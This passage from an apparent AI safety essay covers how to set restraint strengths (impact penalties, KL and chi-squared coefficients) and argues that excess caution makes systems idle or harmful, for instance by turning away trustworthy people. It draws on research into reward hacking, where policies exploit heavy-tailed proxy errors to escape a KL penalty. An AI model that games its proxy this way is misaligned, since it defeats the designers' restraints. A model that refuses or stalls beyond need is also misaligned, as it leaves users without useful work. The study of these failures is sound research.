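The penalty on changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals did better in the same game. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on one pattern-creation task. At 0.1, the agent earned 98 percent of an unrestrained agent's reward and caused just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. They tuned their settings only on this task, then used them on three others, where side effects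 fell to between 39 and about 75 percent of the unrestrained agent's. On one of those three tasks, the agent also earned less reward.

That is fairly good evidence that a rough setting can carry over to similar tasks. It doesn't show how far designers can loosen the restraint, because the sweep included no weight between 0 and 0.1. SafeLife also contains nothing like a catastrophe. When the weight is too small, the agent damages more green cells, but the damage grows gradually, whereas the three-plan agent switches plans all at once.

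A setting that works can also stop working when conditions change. Overman and Bayati built a grid where an agent crosses the habitat of eight species that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In summer, an agent with a fixed weight of 0.2 did more harm than one with an adjustable weight (88 units compared with 61) and spent longer standing still. In winter, the fixed-weight agent did less harm (19 units compared with 55), but it once waited 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, compared with 36 for the adjustable agent. The figures come from single runs of 70 steps and one fixed weight, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

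Their alternative is to let observed harm set the weight. After every step, λ changes by

step size × (observed harm − tolerated rate of harm)

With a step size of 0.1 and a tolerated harm rate of 5 percent, a harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Overman and Bayati proved that this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below the tolerated rate, however the environment behaves, as long as the baseline action is harmless and the agent falls back on it when λ is high enough. Designers therefore don't have to guess a value for λ, or even a range.

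This method automates loosening the setting until something happens, except that harm is what stops it. λ keeps falling as long as nothing goes wrong, so the method finds the edge of the safe range by crossing it. That is acceptable for a harm people can tolerate one time in 20. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### How sharply a KL penalty can fail

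There is less evidence about KL coefficients. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared restraints in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in language model training. In some of these environments, they struggled to tune a penalty on the policy's choice of actions to prevent exploitation of the proxy while still allowing a meaningful improvement over the base policy.

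The toy case with the mistaken judge suggests why tuning might be difficult. Bad outputs are 5 percent of what the trained policy produces at β = 0.6 and 60 percent at β = 0.2, so setting β too low by a factor of three is enough to make most outputs bad.

As β is lowered, rarer mistakes appear later but more suddenly. If one in a million of the base policy's outputs is bad, instead of one in 100, the share of bad outputs from the trained policy is still about 2 percent at β = 0.1, but it reaches 62 percent at β = 0.07 and 99.8 percent at β = 0.05. Designers who halve β at each step would go straight from a system that looks nearly fine to one whose outputs are almost all bad. However, the range of safe settings above the drop is wider, so a rough choice on the strict side would work.

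### When no setting works

All of this assumes that a good setting exists. Marklund and colleagues proved that one exists for a proxy they constructed, but it isn't guaranteed for other proxies and penalties.

Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant where the measure ranks the options wrongly. Suppose two reactions are equally productive, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases three tonnes of oxygen. A penalty on the mass of waste favours the toxic reaction at every λ above zero. If the harmless reaction is more productive, with a proxy utility of 1 compared with 0.8, the plant chooses it only when λ is below 0.1. The toxic reaction beats inaction as soon as λ falls below 0.8, so designers who start with a high λ and lower it until the plant first produces something will get the toxic reaction. Lindner and colleagues add that such a penalty also discourages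 improvements nobody asked for, such as capturing carbon dioxide at no extra cost.

In other cases the useful act is itself a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if an AI visibly achieves anything, people may report and discuss it, and the discussion may affect economic policy or the later development of AI. Such an AI must either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever the penalty's weight. They propose changing what the penalty counts. For example, two AIs could each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI's penalty covers only the worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying the right coordinate adds almost nothing to that AI's penalty.

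Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail at every coefficient. Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme values are rare but not extraordinarily rare. If the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy beats that score while staying within that divergence. For instance, suppose the base policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³:

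1. Take the outputs that score above a million. The base policy produces one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.
2. Raise that probability to one in 10,000 and leave everything else in proportion.
3. The average score rises by at least 100, since one output in 10,000 now scores more than a million.
4. The KL divergence is only about 0.003, so even at β = 1,000 the penalty is about 3 points.

Raising the conservatism parameter β to a million does not help, because a policy that aims for scores above a trillion still gains 100 points for a penalty of less than 0.01. If the chance of exceeding a score t fell exponentially, as e^(−t), such a policy would have a divergence of about 100, and the penalty would exceed the gain for any β above 1.

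When the huge scores are errors and true utility is not heavy-tailed, the extra reward brings no extra utility, and the policy ends up no better than its base. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this failure to improve, which need not be a disaster. But the same mathematics applies to harm. If the harms the base policy might cause are heavy-tailed, another policy can be very close to it in KL divergence and far more harmful on average.

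By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also proved that lowering β toward zero raises true utility without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and both proxy and utility have no upper bound. Under those assumptions, almost any loose setting will work. The precision the coefficient needs therefore depends on the tail of the proxy's errors, which designers can't see in ordinary outputs.

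Quantilizers have a similar weakness. When the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, the average true utility returns to the base policy's level as q approaches zero, because nearly everything in a very small top fraction is there because of error. A moderate q may still help, so the choice of q matters here.

The evidence from real reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, and 16,000 responses from a chatbot with one of them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with very high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They caution that the errors are probably not independent of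 true utility and that future reward models may have heavier tails. They also doubt that ordinary training would find the extreme policies in their proof, and note that such policies can't exist if the reward is bounded.

Changing the distance measure is another response. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes. They compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, a distribution known as the occupancy measure, because small differences in action can add up. A driver who steers very slightly to the left at every moment ends up in the wrong lane. Kwa and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't remove the weakness, as their result also holds for the KL divergence between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

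χ² = sum of new² / base, minus 1

Here new and base are the probabilities of each situation and action under the two policies. Squaring makes the divergence very large when something extremely rare becomes merely rare. The policy that raised a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000 has a KL divergence of 0.003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r across the base policy's behaviour. They proved that a chi-squared penalty gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. One can derive such a limit by treating the proxy as r times the true reward plus an unrelated error, with everything measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The error then has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a change of policy can move its average by at most that times √χ². So

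true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

Any weight on √χ² between √(1 − r²) and 1 guarantees that a departure from the base policy improves the true reward if it raises the penalized objective. At r = 0.99 that range is 0.14 to 1, about 7-fold, but it narrows to 0.6 to 1 at r = 0.8 and 0.87 to 1 at r = 0.5. With a weight of 1 or more, no departure raises the penalized objective, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². Below the range, the agent may still do well, but this isn't guaranteed.

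Penalizing occupancy measures led to higher true reward than penalizing actions in every environment tested, and the chi-squared version tended to be less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version. Choosing a weight from the formula still requires an estimate of r, which, like the angle in the stopping rule described earlier, is a fact about the true objective but can't replace it.

Rare disasters can make that estimate wrong. Suppose r is 0.8 in ordinary behaviour, but once in a million actions the base policy also causes a disaster with a loss of 1,000 standard deviations, and the proxy does not reflect that loss. The true correlation is then about 0.57, and the lowest weight with a guarantee is 0.82 instead of 0.6. A sample of 10,000 actions would almost certainly miss the disaster, so designers who rely on the sample would probably choose a weight that is too low.

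## Unequal costs of too much and too little caution

Designers who can't tell how strict a setting has to be can still choose one that is probably stricter than necessary. This looks sensible if too much caution only makes a system less useful while too little can cause a disaster, and it doesn't require measuring the harm at each setting. How much extra strictness to choose depends on how much worse too little caution is than too much, and on how uncertain the designers are about the level they need.

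### The rule for linear losses

Let s be the strictness the designers choose and x the strictness they need, both measured as log₁₀ λ, so one unit is a factor of ten in the impact weight. The loss is b for each unit that s falls below x and a for each unit that s exceeds x. The designers don't know x, and F(s) is the probability they assign to x being no higher than s.

1. Raise s by a tiny amount h.
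2. With probability 1 − F(s), the setting was too loose, and the change saves b·h.
3. With probability F(s), the setting was already strict enough, and the change wastes a·h.
4. Raising s is therefore worthwhile until b·(1 − F(s)) = a·F(s), which gives F(s) = b/(a + b).

The best setting is the b/(a + b) quantile of the designers' beliefs. (This quantile is unrelated to the q of a quantilizer.) If a shortfall and an excess are equally bad, it is the median of those beliefs. If a shortfall is 99 times as bad as an excess, it is the setting the designers are 99 percent sure is strict enough.

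Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) derive the same rule for forecasters in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* and note that it holds for any distribution of beliefs. Zellner points out in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* that a rational forecast is therefore often biased. For the same reason, a setting that usually turns out too strict can be the right choice.

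The margin depends heavily on the shape of the belief distribution. The table gives the margin above the central guess in powers of ten, so a margin of 2 means a λ 100 times that guess.

| Beliefs about log₁₀ λ | Margin if b = 99a | Margin if b = 999a |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.33 (λ 212 times higher) | 3.09 (1,230 times) |
| Mean and standard deviation of 1 known, shape unknown | 4.92 (84,000 times) | 15.8 (6 quadrillion times) |
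| Cauchy, scale 1 | 31.8 | 318 |

A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve with very heavy tails. Half its probability lies within one scale unit of the median, but the chance of being more than s units above the median shrinks only in proportion to 1/s. A system with a margin of 32 factors of ten would in practice do nothing.

The middle row uses a rule that Herbert Scarf published in 1958 for a newsvendor who has to order papers before knowing how many will sell. It minimizes the expected cost under the worst distribution with the given mean and variance. With p = b/(a + b), the margin in standard deviations is

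(2p − 1) / (2·√(p(1 − p)))

*On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) reports Scarf's finding that this stays close to the answer for a normal distribution when p is between 0.05 and 0.95. At p = 0.95, the cost ratio is 19. Above that ratio, the shape of the tail matters more and more.

The tails of the designers' beliefs also determine how much damage a wrong cost ratio does. Losses here are in units of a, the cost of being ten times too strict. With normal beliefs, designers who assume a ratio of 99 when the true ratio is 999 raise their expected loss from 3.4 to 5.7. The opposite mistake raises it from 2.7 to 3.1. With Cauchy beliefs, the same two mistakes add about 450 and 210 to the expected loss, respectively. (The total expected loss is then infinite at every setting, but the differences between settings are finite, so the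 rule still works.) A rough ratio is therefore nearly useless when uncertainty has heavy tails. When the tails are thin, a rough ratio is good enough, and it is better to guess too high than too low.

Even a small probability of heavy tails can greatly increase the margin when the cost ratio is high. Suppose the designers are 99 percent sure that the normal distribution describes their uncertainty and give the Cauchy the other 1 percent. The margin then rises from 3.1 to 3.6 at a ratio of 999, but from 3.7 to about 32 at a ratio of 9,999. Das and colleagues found a related effect in their inventory experiments. Mixing a small amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into ordinary demand made the robust order better than the ordinary one at high cost ratios.

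Linear losses may also understate the harm of a large shortfall. Hal Varian's 1975 study of real estate assessment introduced a loss that grows exponentially for errors in one direction and roughly linearly in the other, and Zellner studied it further in 1986. For normal beliefs with standard deviation σ, the best margin is cσ²/2, where c is the rate of exponential growth. If each missing factor of ten in λ multiplies the damage by about ten, c is 2.3. The margin is then 1.15 factors of ten at σ = 1, which puts λ at 14 times the central guess, and 4.6 at σ = 2, which puts it at 40,000 times. Christoffersen and Diebold stress that this formula depends on normality. With Cauchy beliefs, the expected damage is infinite at every setting, and a stricter setting always looks better.

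### The cost ratio as a value judgment

The rule removes the need to judge harm at each setting, but choosing the ratio of b to a still requires a judgment about harm. Steel describes the same judgment in environmental policy in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. How much evidence of safety a new technology needs depends on how people weigh unnecessary regulation against damage to health or the environment.

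Designers who ignore the relative seriousness of different errors still make a judgment about it. *What should AI see?* (2022), a paper on classifying images, shows that the standard rule for choosing a class amounts to treating every mistake as equally serious. Similarly, a team that uses its median guess for λ has in effect decided that a and b are equal.

This judgment requires much less information than specifying an objective. Only relative costs affect the decision, so designers only need to say how bad a disaster is compared with a unit of wasted caution. If plausible ratios run from 1 to a million and the nearest factor of ten is precise enough, there are seven possible answers, which is less than three bits of information. A ratio of 99 also doesn't give a system anything to maximize. The reply therefore holds against this objection, provided that the designers' uncertainty has thin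 tails.

A cost ratio is harder to choose for a system with many uses. One language model may write both recipes and prescriptions, where mistakes have very different costs. Kaivanto (2025) proposes that regulators and companies learn the expected cost ratio of a new technology through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials. But Kaivanto considers foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI products, a poor fit for such trials because their generality makes it impossible to identify the costs of mistakes credibly. Designers could set a separate ratio for each use, but only if they can also restrain the system separately in each.

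Another option is to cap the worse kind of error and then reduce the other as far as the cap allows, which statisticians call Neyman–Pearson classification. The cap replaces the ratio, but setting it still requires a judgment about acceptable harm. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns that the second error rate may remain unacceptably high. In its example, the method generally kept one error rate below a 25 percent target while the other was well above it. The paper's solution lets the classifier leave some cases undecided and caps both error rates among the cases it decides. An AI system could likewise pass doubtful decisions to a person, if there are enough people to handle them.

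### Infinite costs and the precautionary principle

As b grows, b/(a + b) approaches 1 and the recommended setting gets ever stricter. With normally distributed beliefs this happens slowly. Even when b/a is a billion, λ is only about a million times higher than the median guess. But if designers treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad, no finite setting is strict enough, and the system must do nothing.

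The same difficulty arises in debates over the precautionary principle. In its mild forms, the principle is that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay guarding against serious harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts those forms but rejects the strong form, which demands regulation of any possible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it forbids every option, including inaction, because inaction has risks too. Slow drug approval protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps useful ones from them. A ban on nuclear power may increase coal burning, and a strict limit on arsenic in tap water may make the water so expensive that people switch to private wells with more arsenic. Under the strong form, the rule's a and b are both infinite, so their ratio is undefined.

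Steel answers that a precaution should be proportional to the plausibility and severity of the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. Steel uses a carbon tax as an example. He argues that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, whereas an effective tax would lower world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A rule against catastrophic risks therefore supports the tax without forbidding it.

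When too much caution is harmful but not catastrophic, proportionality keeps the reply from leading to paralysis. But designers can't use it to choose a setting. The most efficient setting is the loosest one that still prevents the catastrophe, and designers would have to solve the original calibration problem to find it.

A review of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe, and that his approach can count the same harm two or three times, because scientists apply cautious standards of evidence and regulators then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' findings. Teams that calibrate AI systems could easily do the same. Suppose λ depends on three independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of one factor of ten. A single 99 percent margin on the combined estimate makes λ about 11,000 times higher. If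 three people each add a 99 percent margin to their own estimate, λ is 9.5 million times higher. To avoid this, evaluators should report their best estimates with the uncertainty, and leave the margin to whoever sets λ.

Precautionary rules that tolerate some risk also have logical problems. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a rule that ignores sufficiently small differences in catastrophic risk violates transitivity. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. For example, designers might loosen a restraint in 1,000 steps, each of which makes the system more useful and adds one in 100,000 to the risk of disaster. The rule permits each step but forbids the combined change, because it adds a risk of 1 percent. A rule that ignores all risks below a fixed threshold avoids this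 problem, but decision-makers then have to evaluate all their policies together, which Stefánsson considers impossible in practice. Steel accepts that he must reject some standard principles of rational choice. A finite cost ratio avoids both problems because it gives weight to every small increase in risk, though many defenders of precaution would call this ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Sometimes designers know too little to describe their beliefs with any distribution. One rule for such cases is maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, has published the argument that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this rule. Sunstein supports precautions against catastrophic worst cases in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), but in *Maximin* (2020) he calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation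 in general. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he argues that the choice should depend on how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and on what people give up to avoid it. Suppose one option has outcomes between −5 and 10 and another has outcomes between −6 and 15. Maximin picks the first, but that makes sense only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal. People can often make such comparisons roughly without knowing any probabilities. His approach supports a very strict setting when a disaster would be terrible and the system's benefits are small, but it gives much less guidance when the benefits are also very large.

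### When the margin is wider than the useful range

Under the linear rule, each extra factor of ten in λ adds the same loss, a, but usefulness can disappear all at once. The agent with three plans was both safe and useful only when λ was between 0.044 and 0.6. If the designers' median guess for the level they need is exactly right, at 0.044, a cost ratio of 99 and a standard deviation of one factor of ten would still lead them to choose a λ 212 times higher, about 9.4. The agent would never move at that level.

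For the margin to fit inside that 13.5-fold range, the standard deviation of the designers' beliefs would have to be below a factor of about three (0.49 in log10 units), or about 2.3 at a ratio of 999. Erring on the strict side therefore produces a useful system only if the designers already know the required level fairly well or the range is very wide. Where no setting is both safe and useful, the reply can only support leaving the system idle.

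If the system does nothing, the designers at least learn that they have set λ too high. They could then lower it step by step, but each step reduces the safety margin, and they are again searching for the lowest safe value.

### When too much caution does harm

An idle or timid system can also cause harm, which raises a and reduces the margin that the rule recommends. *Humble Machines* (2022) illustrates this with an AI system that decides whom to trust. The more its designers want to avoid trusting the wrong people, the more trustworthy people it turns away. Suppose half the applicants are trustworthy and their scores average two standard deviations above everyone else's. If the designers treat trusting the wrong person as equally harmful to rejecting a trustworthy one, the system rejects 16 percent of the trustworthy applicants. If they treat it as 99 times as harmful, the system rejects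 90 percent. If they overlooked most of the harm of rejection and the true ratio is 9, the system should reject 54 percent.

Designers may well make that kind of mistake. Sunstein argues that loss aversion leads people to focus on what a new activity might destroy and neglect the benefits they forgo by avoiding it. Steel, by contrast, cites many historical cases in which too little precaution did severe damage and relatively few in which too much held back a useful technology. The two arguments are compatible, since people can overlook forgone benefits even if those benefits are usually smaller than the harms. But Steel's cases come from environmental policy, so they are weak evidence about the cost ratio for any particular AI system.

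Excess caution can also cause harm by driving users to a less careful alternative, as in the example of the private wells. Suppose an AI system causes harm in 2 percent of uses at a moderate setting and 1 percent at a strict one, while a less careful rival causes harm in 10 percent. If a share *r* of users switch to the rival because the strict system is too unhelpful, the overall rate of harm is 1 + 9*r* percent. Once more than one user in nine switches, the strict setting leads to more harm than the moderate one. The reply can still hold if the designers include this switching in *a*, but they then have to predict what users will do and how harmful the rival is, which takes more evaluation than the reply was supposed to need.

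The reply fails completely when inaction is as dangerous as recklessness, as it is for a system driving a car on a highway. When a and b are equal, the rule gives the median guess with no margin, because neither direction of error is safer. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a baseline that experts know to be safe, which for a car might mean pulling over and stopping. Excess caution would then cause only a delay, and the argument for a strict setting would apply again. They add that designing such a baseline takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible, and they consider it an open problem for any task that requires continuous control.
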